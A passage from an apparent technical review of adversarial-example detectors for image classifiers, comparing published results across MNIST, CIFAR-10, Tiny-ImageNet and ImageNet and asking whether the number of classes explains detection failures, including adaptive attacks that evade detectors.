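Yu and colleagues give two reasons for the lower rates on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier tolerated only a tenth as much noise, which they attribute to less varied training images and a lack of data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). CIFAR-10 images are also much smaller, and theoretical work they cite suggests that images with fewer pixels lie further from class boundaries. Clean CIFAR-10 images therefore fit both of the detector's assumptions less well.

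Neither explanation involves the number of classes, but a classifier with 1,000 classes also has more boundaries, and one of them may be close to a given image. That would help this detector, which relies on clean images being near a boundary. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of image size. It also used a different classifier, VGG-19, for CIFAR-10. The detector did better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 against CW, but worse against PGD. At a false alarm rate of 20%, it caught 69% to 81% of CW examples on ImageNet and 37% to 74% on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack's learning rate. Against PGD, it caught 49% to 61% on ImageNet and 66% to almost 100% on CIFAR-10.

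The second and third measurements make the detector slow. Checking a clean ImageNet photograph took about five seconds, so checking a million would take about 58 days on one machine. Here, too, having 100 times as many classes did not make detection slower. Clean CIFAR-10 images took slightly longer than ImageNet ones, mainly because the classifier was so confident about them that the untargeted attack needed many steps.

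### False alarms with 2,622 classes

*NIC*, a 2019 conference paper by Ma, Liu and colleagues, presents a detector that looks for unusual behaviour inside the classifier. It uses two kinds of check, both trained only on clean images. The value check models the normal output of each layer. The provenance check uses a small classifier attached to each layer to predict the label from that layer's output, and models which predictions normally follow each other in neighbouring layers. If the prediction is strongly "bee" at one layer and strongly "palace" at the next, the check treats the image as suspicious.

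The two checks catch different attacks. The value check alone caught 99% of FGSM examples, which change every pixel a little, but at most 29% of L0 CW examples. The provenance check alone caught all of the L0 CW examples but only 30% of the FGSM examples. The checks also raised false alarms on different photographs, since their separate false alarm rates of 1.4% and 5.8% add up to the 7.2% of clean photographs they flagged together. Requiring both checks to agree would remove almost all the false alarms but miss most FGSM examples.

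With both checks, NIC caught 89% to 100% of the adversarial examples in each ImageNet test, which used 100 examples per attack. A perfect score on 100 examples is compatible with a true detection rate of about 97%. The false alarm rates were 7.2% with MobileNet, 9.9% with VGG-19, 13.8% with Inception v3 and 14.6% with ResNet-50.

Ma and colleagues also report ImageNet results for feature squeezing and for a detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). LID describes how quickly the number of an image's neighbours grows with distance, measured on the classifier's internal values. As before, where two figures are given, the first is for attacks that target the next class and the second for attacks that target the least likely class.

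| Detector | False alarm rate | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW, L2 | CW, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 7.2% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 96%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| LID | 14.5% | 82% | 78% | 83% | 78%, 80% | 79%, 80% |
| Feature squeezing | 8.3% | 43% | 64% | 79% | 92%, 100% | 98%, 100% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that LID does not scale well to ImageNet. Its average detection rate was 93% on MNIST, 90% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet. They explain that clean ImageNet photographs contain more noise and lie further apart, which makes them harder to separate from adversarial ones.

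The comparison is flawed because the text names Inception v3 as the ImageNet classifier, but NIC's 7.2% false alarm rate is for MobileNet. With Inception v3, the rate was nearly twice as high. The feature squeezing figures also match, after rounding, those Xu and colleagues had published for MobileNet. If the other detectors' figures are for Inception v3, NIC raised more false alarms than feature squeezing and about as many as LID, although it still caught more attacks.

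All three detectors had more false alarms on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. This differs from the HOLMES results, where two of the three voting rules raised fewer on ImageNet. But Ma and colleagues also tested the detectors on a face recognition network with 2,622 output labels, far more than ImageNet has:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of classes | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 2,622 |
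| False alarms, NIC | 3.7% | 3.8% | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| False alarms, LID | about 4.5% | 5.6% | 14.5% | 4.8% |
| False alarms, feature squeezing | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% | 3.3% |

All three detectors had lower false-alarm rates on faces than on ImageNet, and two had their lowest rates on faces. If the number of classes were the main cause of false alarms, the rates should have been highest on faces. Ma and colleagues attribute the higher rates on ImageNet to the size and variety of its photographs. Variety seems the more likely cause, because VGG networks usually take images of 224 × 224 pixels for both, and portraits resemble one another much more than photographs of bees, palaces and modems do.

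The provenance check makes this comparison more direct because its input grows with the number of classes. It uses the predictions of two layers, which means 20 numbers for CIFAR-10, 2,000 for ImageNet and 5,244 for faces. Its false alarm rates were 2.6%, 5.8% and 0.2% respectively, so the rate was lowest for the largest input.

The face test measured detection only for a Trojan attack, in which an attacker first alters the classifier so that a special patch in the image triggers the wrong label. Its detection rates are therefore not comparable with those on ImageNet. Its false alarm rates are easier to compare because they depend only on clean images, but the test still used a different classifier and a different kind of picture.

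### Logits that are too high and logits that are too low

HOLMES relies on adversarial examples having unusually low winning logits. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* presents a detector for the opposite case, a winning logit that is too high. In one example from the paper, ResNet-50 labelled three adversarial versions of an arctic fox photograph as a radio with 100% confidence, but their winning logits were very different.

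The detector has one threshold per class, based on the winning logits of clean training images that the classifier labels correctly. Let Q1 be the value that a quarter of these logits fall below and Q3 the value that three quarters fall below. The threshold is:

T = Q3 + k × (Q3 − Q1)

For instance, if Q1 is 15, Q3 is 21 and k is 3, the threshold is 39. With k = 3, the detector flagged 0.009% of clean ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, 0.03% with VGG-16 and 0.07% with Inception v3. At the ResNet-50 rate, a service that receives a million clean images would get about 90 false alarms. The researchers also raised k until the detector flagged no clean images in either the training or the test set, which required values between 3.9 and 4.9 on ImageNet.

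They then looked for the highest logits that an attack could produce, using BIM and the L2 version of CW. The highest was about seven times as large on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST, and about 200 times as large on ImageNet as on MNIST. From these values they calculated the share of the logit range, from zero to the attack's maximum, that lies above the threshold:

| Dataset and classifier | Image width in pixels | Share of the logit range above the threshold |
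|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 28 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, extended LeNet-5 | 32 | 68% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 224 | 75% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 224 | 79% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 299 | 89% |

The paper treats these shares as approximate detection rates, which would be right only if adversarial examples were spread evenly over the whole range. With ResNet-50, the threshold averaged 21% of the highest logit an attack reached, and any attack that stops below the threshold goes undetected. The table does show that attacks can push logits further above the clean range on larger images. The largest increase in the share was between MNIST and CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes, so a larger number of classes did not cause it.

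Whether an attack leaves the logits too high or too low depends mainly on when it stops, as the margin κ in the CW attack shows. In the earlier invented example, the clean bee image had a winning logit of 17.0 and a runner-up of 8.1, a gap of 8.9.

| Setting of κ | Intended gap after the attack | Compared with the clean bee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | much smaller |
| 9 | about 9 | almost the same |
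| 40 | about 40 | much larger |

Wen made the ImageNet examples with κ = 0, whereas *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* used κ = 40 and 100 steps to show how far the logits can rise. Each pattern holds for the paper's own attacks but not for adversarial examples in general.

Roth and colleagues drew a straight line from each clean image to its PGD version and found that the label changed, on average, 43% of the way along. The remaining 57% took the image further into the wrong class. Their adversarial examples ended up slightly further from the nearest class boundary than the clean images were, so a detector that flags small gaps between logits would probably have missed many of them.

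An attacker can also aim for an intermediate level of confidence. On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues found that the classifier's average confidence was 75.5% for clean photographs, 99.7% for BIM examples and about 76% for L2 CW examples, for which they had adjusted the attack to produce higher confidence. Averages can hide differences in spread, and equal probabilities do not guarantee equal logits, but the difference between these CW examples and clean photographs was clearly a much weaker clue for detection than with κ = 0.

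Combining a lower and an upper threshold would catch attacks that stop very early or very late, but not those whose logits look normal. An informed attacker can aim for normal values directly. Yu and colleagues did this by swapping the clean image's probabilities for the true class and the target class, and using the result as the attack's goal. They chose this goal because pushing the target's probability to 100% would have made the image easier to detect with noise.

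### How much of ImageNet each test covered

The ImageNet tests differ greatly in how many classes and images they use. Metzen and colleagues reduced the whole task to ten classes. Wen also measured false alarms on ten classes but kept all of the classifier's outputs, so this is a much better test of detection with 1,000 classes.

| Detector | Clean photographs | Attacks on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
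| Feature squeezing | 900, half of them used to set the threshold | 100 photographs for each of nine versions |
| Log-odds test | number not given | PGD only |
| Noise and gradient steps | 1,000, one per class | PGD and CW |
| Logit threshold | all classes | BIM and CW, aimed at ten random classes |
| NIC | a random fifth of the dataset | 100 examples for each version |

One photograph per class is enough for a fair estimate of the overall false alarm rate. With 1,000 photographs, a rate of 5% has a 95% margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. But one photograph is too few to estimate the rate for any particular class, so a detector could flag half of all photographs of Persian cats without the test revealing it. The ten classes in the logit threshold experiment matter mainly for the attack results, because the highest possible logit varies from class to class. The researchers measured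 false alarms on all classes.

The five detectors' ImageNet results all come from convolutional networks designed between 2014 and 2017, not from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. A detector's settings may not work for these newer classifiers. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* found that even VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both convolutional networks, produce very different distributions of logits for the same clean photographs. Noise tests also need new thresholds, because classifiers differ in how much noise they tolerate.

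### Feature squeezing in other developers' tests

Several developers compared their detector with feature squeezing, so readers can see how much a result depends on the test. Yu and colleagues ran feature squeezing on ResNet-101 with a false alarm rate of 5%. Their version of the CW attack limits how much any pixel value can change and, within that limit, moves the image far into the wrong class.

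| Test | Attack | False alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | CW, L2 | 8.3% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Xu and colleagues | BIM | 8.3% | 64.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | PGD, limit 0.03 | 5% | 66.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | CW, limit 0.03 | 5% | 30.4% |
| Yu and colleagues | CW, limit 0.1 | 5% | 1.4% |

None of these attackers knew about the detector. The higher false alarm rate in the first test explains only a little of the difference, since allowing 10% false alarms raised the 30.4% to just 33.6%. The main reason is probably how far the attack moves the image past the class boundary. An image that has barely crossed it often returns to its original label after smoothing, while one deep inside the wrong class keeps the wrong label in every copy. The classifier then gives similar probabilities to the image and its copies, as it does for a clean photograph.

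The choice of test can change which dataset looks harder. Xu and colleagues found that feature squeezing detected slightly more adversarial examples on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, 85.9% compared with 84.5%. When Yu and colleagues tested it at a false alarm rate of 10%, it caught 73.7% on ImageNet and 89.2% on CIFAR-10. Someone who saw only the second result might conclude that feature squeezing does not scale to 1,000 classes.

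Roth and colleagues compared their 99% detection rate for PGD on ImageNet with 64% for feature squeezing. The 64% comes from the BIM test by Xu and colleagues, which used a different classifier and allowed changes only half as large. Roth and colleagues point out that weaker attacks are harder to detect, so the difference in attacks may explain part of the gap.

A detector's overall detection rate depends on which attacks its developers include in the test. Six of the nine attack versions in the ImageNet test by Xu and colleagues were forms of CW. Feature squeezing caught an average of 98% of the examples from those six, and an average of 62% of the examples from FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. If the test had used only those last three attacks, with equal numbers of successful examples from each, the overall rate would have been 24 points lower than the published 85.9%.

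## Comparisons that hold the detector or the dataset fixed

Aldahdooh and colleagues removed some of these differences by running eight detectors themselves on MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. They ran seven of them on both CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. Six of the seven caught fewer adversarial examples on Tiny-ImageNet. But these two datasets differ in much more than the number of classes. Other experiments come closer to varying only the number of classes, or only the number of outputs a detector uses.

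### Eight detectors on four datasets

The attackers in this comparison did not know about the detectors and counted any wrong label as a success. One of the eight detectors, KD+BU, combines kernel density, which measures how typical the network's internal values for an image are of a class, with Bayesian uncertainty, which measures how much the output varies when random units of the network are switched off. Another, SFAD, which Aldahdooh and colleagues developed themselves, combines tests of uncertainty and confidence with a check on whether several additional classifiers agree with the original one.

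The table gives average results for white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the classifier. The first number is the detection rate and the second is the false alarm rate, both in percent.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 53.0 / 2.3 | 46.3 / 3.9 | 48.7 / 8.6 | 30.6 / 1.9 |
| LID | 76.1 / 1.2 | 67.1 / 10.0 | 58.5 / 10.8 | 45.9 / 8.1 |
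| NSS | 77.2 / 0 | 47.9 / 6.6 | 54.2 / 0.5 | 44.8 / 21.9 |
| Feature squeezing | 94.6 / 5.3 | 43.9 / 5.1 | 35.1 / 5.1 | 28.6 / 5.3 |
| MagNet | 78.7 / 0.2 | 10.1 / 0.8 | 40.4 / 0.5 | 1.2 / 0.9 |
| DNR | 67.2 / 10.0 | 27.2 / 10.0 | 34.5 / 10.0 | not run |
| SFAD | 90.0 / 10.8 | 51.7 / 10.9 | 49.8 / 11.0 | 35.5 / 16.4 |
| NIC | 99.8 / 10.1 | 78.7 / 10.1 | 85.7 / 10.0 | 100 / 10.1 |

The table is better for comparing datasets than for comparing detectors, because the researchers aimed for a false alarm rate of 5% with some detectors and 10% with others.

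For most detectors, the detection rate falls most between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The six detectors that got worse on Tiny-ImageNet caught an average of 78% of adversarial examples on MNIST, 45% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on Tiny-ImageNet. They lost 34 percentage points between MNIST and CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes, and another 13 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200.

A detector can get worse even when its detection rate barely changes. NSS caught almost as many adversarial examples on Tiny-ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, but its false alarm rate more than tripled. In five of the 17 attack settings on Tiny-ImageNet, it flagged a smaller share of the adversarial examples than of the clean images, which is worse than guessing. SFAD did the same in six settings. MagNet flagged about 1% of both adversarial and clean images. The researchers had aimed for 5% false alarms, so the threshold was stricter than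 intended, and MagNet might have distinguished the images somewhat with a looser one.

The results also depend on how the attacker makes the examples. When Aldahdooh and colleagues made them on a substitute classifier and used them against the original, SFAD caught 65.5% on CIFAR-10 and 66.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, while NSS caught 46.8% on CIFAR-10 and 53.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. Both detectors still had more false alarms on Tiny-ImageNet. The two tests are not equally hard, because the substitute for CIFAR-10 was nearly identical to the original classifier, while the one for Tiny-ImageNet was a different type of network.

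### Equal settings and unequal attacks

The averages in the table cover somewhat different attacks, with 19 settings on MNIST, 18 on CIFAR-10 and 17 on each of the other two datasets. Thirteen settings appear on all three colour datasets. Averaging only those gives the following detection rates:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 56.5% | 51.7% | 29.4% |
| LID | 75.6% | 61.9% | 42.5% |
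| NSS | 56.4% | 70.6% | 46.6% |
| Feature squeezing | 36.2% | 36.5% | 26.6% |
| MagNet | 6.1% | 42.0% | 1.3% |
| SFAD | 52.5% | 53.4% | 39.8% |
| NIC | 79.7% | 84.9% | 100% |

LID declines by 33 points from CIFAR-10 to Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 21 in the published averages, while feature squeezing declines by 10 points, compared with 15. Every detector except NIC still does worse on Tiny-ImageNet than on either ten-class colour dataset, so the choice of attacks in the average does not fully explain the decline.

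But using the same settings does not make the attacks equally strong. One version of PGD limits the sum of the changes to an image (the L1 measure) to 15. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the average change is at most 0.005 per number. A Tiny-ImageNet image has 12,288 numbers, so the average is at most 0.001. After this attack, the CIFAR-10 classifier still labelled 5% of images correctly and the Tiny-ImageNet classifier 45%. LID caught 69% of the successful examples on CIFAR-10 and none on Tiny-ImageNet. The weaker attack on Tiny-ImageNet may explain much of this difference.

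In five of the 17 settings on Tiny-ImageNet, LID flagged no images, whether clean or adversarial. KD+BU did the same in seven. The way they were trained may explain this. For each adversarial example, the researchers also gave the detector a clean image and a copy with random noise, and labelled both as clean, so about a third of the training images were adversarial. If the detector's measurements do not separate clean images from adversarial ones, it gives every image a score of about 0.33 and flags nothing, because the usual threshold is 0.5.

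Complete failures like this account for much of LID's decline. Without them, its average over all published settings would be 71% on CIFAR-10, where it failed completely once, and 65% on Tiny-ImageNet. A detector that flags nothing at one threshold may still score adversarial examples slightly higher than clean images. The AUC would show this, but Aldahdooh and colleagues report only the two rates.

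### What else changes between the datasets

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| Numbers per image | 784 | 3,072 | 3,072 | 12,288 |
| Training images per class | 6,000 | 5,000 | about 7,300 | 500 |
| Classifier | small network | small network | small network | DenseNet-201 |
| Classifier's test accuracy | 98.7% | 89.1% | 95.0% | 65% |

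Every row of this table differs between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and Tiny-ImageNet's images are also more varied. The researchers trained the three small networks from scratch but started DenseNet-201 from weights others had trained on ImageNet.

NSS helps separate some of these causes because it uses only pixel statistics, so its false alarms cannot come from having to tell 200 classes apart. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute them to the many noisy images in Tiny-ImageNet. NSS detects deviations from the statistics of natural images, and a noisy photograph can deviate from them without any attack. The number of classes could still affect NSS indirectly, because it influences which adversarial examples the attack produces for training.

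For feature squeezing, the classifier is a more likely cause. A classifier that is right only 65% of the time is probably often unsure, so smoothing a clean image may change its predicted probabilities a lot. The operator then has to raise the threshold to keep the false alarm rate at 5%, and more adversarial examples fall below it. But in its developers' tests, feature squeezing did slightly better on ImageNet, with a classifier that was right 68% of the time, than on CIFAR-10. So neither low accuracy nor a large number of classes always leads to poor detection.

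Of the detectors, KD+BU depends most directly on the number of classes, since it estimates a density for each class. Tiny-ImageNet has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, but the researchers used the same bandwidth for both datasets. The bandwidth sets how far each training image's influence reaches. With fewer images spread over a space with more dimensions, the same bandwidth leaves larger gaps, and clean images can fall into them. A wider bandwidth might have helped. More training images per class probably would have too, so the problem is partly the size of the dataset.

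Detection results differ widely between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, even though the two datasets have the same number of classes and the same image size. In the published averages, MagNet caught 10% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 and 40% on SVHN, while the false alarm rate of NSS was 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on SVHN. LID caught fewer examples on SVHN, although the classifier was more accurate there, so no single property of a dataset ranks the results for all the detectors.

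### The perfect score of NIC

NIC caught every adversarial example on Tiny-ImageNet, including those from all 17 white-box settings and from four attacks that do not use the classifier's gradients. One of those four attacks only shifts and rotates the image. On CIFAR-10, NIC caught 44% of the weaker FGSM examples and 52% of the JSMA examples. Aldahdooh and colleagues do not explain the improvement.

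The false alarm rate is easier to explain. NIC's one-class SVMs draw a boundary around clean data, and a setting called ν determines roughly what share of the training data falls outside it. The researchers set ν to 0.1 for the final SVM, and the false alarm rate was about 10% on all four datasets.

NIC's perfect detection rate could be genuine. NIC models each layer of the classifier separately, and DenseNet-201 has many more layers than the small networks, so an attack has more places to leave a trace. NIC also caught every example from several attacks in its developers' ImageNet tests. Still, a detector that relies on such traces should miss at least a few of the thousands of examples that barely differ from clean images, and no other detector came close to catching every example in this dataset.

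Another possible explanation is that the SVMs memorised their training images. They compute the similarity of two images as exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between the two lists of inner values. The researchers set γ to 1 for the models of individual layers and kept up to 5,000 values per layer. If two lists differ by 0.1 in each of 5,000 values, d² is 50 and the similarity is about 2 × 10^-22. The SVMs would then flag any image outside the training set, whether adversarial or clean. The false alarm rate could be 10% only if the researchers measured it on images used to train the layer models. One point against this explanation is that NIC was far from perfect on the small CIFAR-10 network, which also has large layers.

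NIC's code may also have prepared clean and adversarial images differently, for example by scaling their pixel values differently for DenseNet-201. NIC would then have detected the difference in preparation rather than the attack. The other detectors had no such success with the same examples, so the difference would have to be specific to NIC's code.

The code is public, so other researchers can check this by running NIC on clean photographs that no part of it has seen, processed exactly like the adversarial examples. If NIC flags about 10% of them, its score is probably genuine. If it flags nearly all of them, the 100% detection rate is not evidence about attacks or the number of classes.

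### Changing the number of ImageNet classes

To test directly how the number of classes affects detection, one could train two classifiers of the same kind, for example one on 50 ImageNet classes and one on 1,000, and run the same detector on both. None of the experiments on adversarial examples described so far did this. Huang and Li (2021) did it in *MOS* for out-of-distribution detection, in which the detector looks for images that belong to none of the classifier's classes.

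Huang and Li picked between 50 and 1,000 ImageNet classes at random and trained a classifier on 700 images of each. The unknown images came from four collections of plants, scenes and textures whose classes do not occur in ImageNet. The detector flagged an image if the classifier's largest probability was below a threshold. Huang and Li set this threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of known images.

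| Classes | Unknown images flagged | Unknown images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82.7% | 17.3% |
| 1,000 | 23.1% | 76.9% |

The number of classes clearly mattered in this experiment. The type of network, the image size and the number of training images per class stayed the same, although the total number of training images rose from 35,000 to 700,000. A classifier probably makes more mistakes with 1,000 classes than with 50 because the task is harder, and this lower accuracy may explain part of the effect. But the loss of accuracy would itself result from adding classes, whereas CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet differ in accuracy for many other reasons.

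The decline also depended on the detector. Huang and Li's method divides the 1,000 classes into eight groups, such as animals and plants, and adds an "others" option to each group. A known image should get a low probability for "others" in its own group, while an unknown image should get a high one in every group. The method therefore flags an image if its lowest "others" probability is high. On the plant photographs, going from 50 to 1,000 classes cut the share of unknown images flagged from 79% to 37% with the largest-probability method, but by about five percentage points with the grouping method.

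With all 1,000 classes, six methods flagged very different shares of the unknown images, averaged over the four collections:

| Method | Unknown images flagged | Time for 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 18.3% | 145 minutes |
| Largest probability | 23.0% | 3.1 minutes |
| ODIN | 27.0% | 23.6 minutes |
| Energy | 29.0% | 3.1 minutes |
| KL matching | 45.7% | 20.6 minutes |
| Grouping (MOS) | 60.0% | 3.2 minutes |

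The choice of method therefore matters a great deal even when the number of classes is fixed, and it also affects how running time grows with that number. KL matching compares the probabilities for an image with a typical set of probabilities for every class, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of classes.

There are good reasons to doubt that adversarial detection would decline in the same way. An unknown image goes unnoticed if any class happens to respond strongly to it. If each class independently had a 0.1% chance of doing so, the detector would miss about 5% of unknown images with 50 classes and 63% with 1,000. An adversarial example does not depend on chance in this way, because the attacker deliberately raises the logit of a wrong class. More classes may give the attacker an easier wrong label to aim for, but they help much less if the attacker has already chosen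 a target.

A classifier's confidence, meaning its largest class probability, tends to be low on unknown images, while some attacks push it above the level of clean images. A method that looks for low confidence would miss those adversarial examples whether the classifier has 50 classes or 1,000. Noise tests such as the log-odds test can check whether noise returns the prediction for an adversarial example to its true class, which is always one of the classifier's classes. They can't do this for an unknown image because its true class isn't among the classifier's classes.

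Researchers could easily adapt the experiment by training classifiers on 50, 200 and 1,000 classes, with the same 50 classes in each set, and taking all clean test images from those 50. In one version, the attacker would aim only for labels among the 50 shared classes, so the choice of targets would be the same for every classifier. In a second version, the attacker could use any wrong label. The first version would show how the additional outputs alone affect the detector, and the difference between the two would show how much the attacker gains from having more labels to choose from.

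### Dropping the smallest probabilities

Research on unknown images also offers a reason to keep only the largest outputs that has nothing to do with a shortage of adversarial training data. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, propose a score based on generalised entropy, which measures how widely the classifier spreads its probabilities. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the formula. Sort the probabilities from largest to smallest, keep the first M and add up:

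G = Σ p_i^γ × (1 − p_i)^γ, for i = 1 to M

A high G means that the classifier is uncertain, which suggests an unknown image. The exponent γ lies between 0 and 1. DEEL's *Generalized Entropy*, a guide to an implementation of the method, reports that the method's inventors propose 0.1 for γ. According to the guide, removing the smallest probabilities makes the score less sensitive to small variations.

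This matters with many classes because, at γ = 0.1, a class with a probability of one in a million still adds 0.25 to the score, while a class with a probability of 90% adds only 0.79. Suppose the two largest probabilities for an image are about 90% and 10%, and each of the other 998 classes has about one in a million. One possible change is that the two largest probabilities both become 50%, as happens after an attack that stops at the class boundary. Another is that each of the tiny probabilities doubles, which hardly affects the classifier's prediction.

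| Classes kept (M) | Increase when the top two become equal | Increase when the tiny probabilities double |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 18 |

The meaningless change affects the score about 100 times as much as the meaningful one when all 1,000 classes are kept, but the two changes affect it about equally when only ten are kept.

This supports top-k selection for scores that weight small values heavily. It is less important for other scores. For example, ordinary Shannon entropy, −Σ p_i × ln(p_i), would rise by 0.37 in the first case and by only 0.01 in the second, even with all 1,000 classes included. A detector trained on enough examples can also learn to give small logits little weight, but the HOLMES detectors may not have had enough.

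The best M for unknown images may not be the best k for adversarial examples. An unknown image might need a longer list because it could produce moderate probabilities for dozens of vaguely similar classes, whereas a targeted attack that stops early mainly affects the true class and the target. GEN also works with probabilities, so it cannot use the absolute size of the logits, which is one of the main clues for the HOLMES detectors.

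### Which logits carry the evidence

The network that Li and colleagues trained to restore the original labels gives some indication of what a top-k detector loses. Its most influential inputs, the supporting classes, could be among the largest logits or far down the list. To identify these classes, Li and colleagues calculated how much a small increase in each input logit of an adversarial example would raise the corrected score of the true class relative to the average score of all classes. They recorded the ten most influential logits for each of 1,000 images, then took the ten classes that appeared most often.

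They do not report where the logits of these classes rank. If the ranks were random, on average only 0.6 of the ten supporting classes would be among the 60 largest of the 1,000 logits. The network could learn as well from a small logit as from a large one if the attack changed it consistently.

To check that the supporting classes matter, Li and colleagues subtracted 20 from the logit of each one. The network then almost always failed to restore the right label, which suggests that it relies on those classes. But 20 is a very large change for a logit, and subtracting it from ten other classes might also have confused the network. They do not describe testing this.

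The most influential class for a single image depended on the attack:

- For PGD and a similar attack with momentum (MIM), it was usually "manhole cover", whatever the photograph showed.
- For DeepFool, it was always the true class.
- For CW, it was usually the true class and sometimes "manhole cover".

DeepFool and CW, which ran with a margin of zero, tend to stop close to a class boundary, so the true class usually keeps a high logit and is probably the runner-up. A top-k detector keeps that logit even when k is small. For PGD and MIM, it keeps the logit for "manhole cover" only if that logit happens to be large.

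Tests across attacks support the same conclusion. The table shows how often a network trained on one attack restored the right label after a different attack on ResNet-50.

| Attack used for training | Tested on PGD | Tested on MIM | Tested on DeepFool | Tested on CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 75.4% | 85.7% | 54.5% | 10.3% |
| MIM | 70.3% | 87.8% | 52.7% | 9.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.0% | 0.1% | 76.1% | 19.2% |
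| CW | 4.4% | 5.2% | 73.5% | 66.8% |

The network trained on DeepFool restored almost no labels after PGD or MIM attacks. Li and colleagues explain that the network had learned to rely on the high logit of the true class, which PGD does not preserve. A top-k detector trained on attacks that stop early may have the same weakness. The ImageNet test of HOLMES did not include PGD, so it does not show whether the HOLMES detectors do.

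A detector does not have to restore the label, though, so it could succeed with other evidence. For example, it may flag an image because PGD has made the largest logit unusually high, without using any information about "manhole cover" or the true class.

Two checks would settle much of this. Researchers could record the ranks of the supporting classes in the adversarial examples without running new attacks. They could also train one detector on the k largest logits alone and another on the same logits with their class names, then compare the two on PGD. If the second detector did much better, that would suggest top-k selection loses useful evidence by dropping the class names. Increasing k would not recover that evidence, because sorting even all 1,000 logits by size removes the class names.

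## Tests against attackers who know about the detector

Most of the detection rates so far are for attackers who do not know about the detector. When researchers attack the detector and classifier together, the detection rate usually falls sharply, even on datasets with only ten classes. Almost all of these tests used MNIST or CIFAR-10, so there is little direct evidence for ImageNet.

### Ten detectors on two small datasets

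Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six of them did much worse than their developers had reported, even against attackers who didn't know a detector was in use. Several worked on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

One detector applied principal component analysis to the pixels. It detected adversarial digits because the border pixels of a clean MNIST image are almost always zero, while an attack usually makes some of them slightly positive. CIFAR-10 pictures have no blank border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images there. Another detector, based on kernel density, worked on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial examples looked more typical of their predicted class than the original images did of theirs.

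The one exception, a detector that switches off random units of the classifier, caught 75% of CW examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

Another detector examines the inner values of the classifier. In its developers' tests on ImageNet, the first stage caught 80% of the examples from an older attack with no false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner used the CW attack on the small datasets, the first stage caught 62% on MNIST and 56% on CIFAR-10, with false alarm rates of 37% and 40%. The full detector, which chains several such stages, flagged more than 90% of clean images on both. It probably did well on ImageNet largely because the older attack was weaker.

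None of the ten detectors withstood an informed attacker. Some did force the attacker to change the image more, as these average L2 changes show:

| Detector | Dataset | Change without detector | Change with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network that reads the pixels | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
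| Random units switched off | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Side network of Metzen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Random units switched off | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

People start to notice L2 changes of around 3.8 on MNIST, but a change of 1.1 on CIFAR-10 is still invisible. Image size explains much of this difference. Spread evenly, a change of 3.81 alters each of the 784 pixel values in an MNIST digit by about 14% of the pixel range. A change of 1.1 alters each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2%, and would alter each of the 268,203 values in an ImageNet photograph by only 0.2%. A detector that forces attackers to make changes five times larger may therefore offer little protection on large photographs, whatever the number of classes.

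Carlini and Wagner warn against testing a detector on MNIST alone. They found that methods tested only on MNIST usually prevented accurate classification on CIFAR-10, missed even FGSM examples there, or were even easier for an informed attacker to evade than on MNIST. They recommend using several datasets and expected that harder ones, such as ImageNet, might become necessary as detectors improved. If a detector works on MNIST and fails on ImageNet, the extra 990 classes may not be the cause, because the detector might already have failed on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, like MNIST.

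### Imitating the logits of clean images

Detectors that read logits rely on attacks producing unusual values. In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) tested whether an attacker can avoid producing them. Their "logit mimicry" attack creates adversarial examples whose logits, with and without added noise, resemble the average logits of clean images in the target class.

They tried it on CIFAR-10 against the log-odds test of Roth and colleagues and against a small neural network that takes the same information as input. They then trained the network on the new examples, attacked it again, and repeated this cycle 25 times. The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 5%.

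| Detector | Earlier attack | Attack adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds test | 99.9% | 2.2% |
| Network trained on CW examples | 100% | 1.6% |
| Network trained on mimicry examples | 62.7% | 1.7% |
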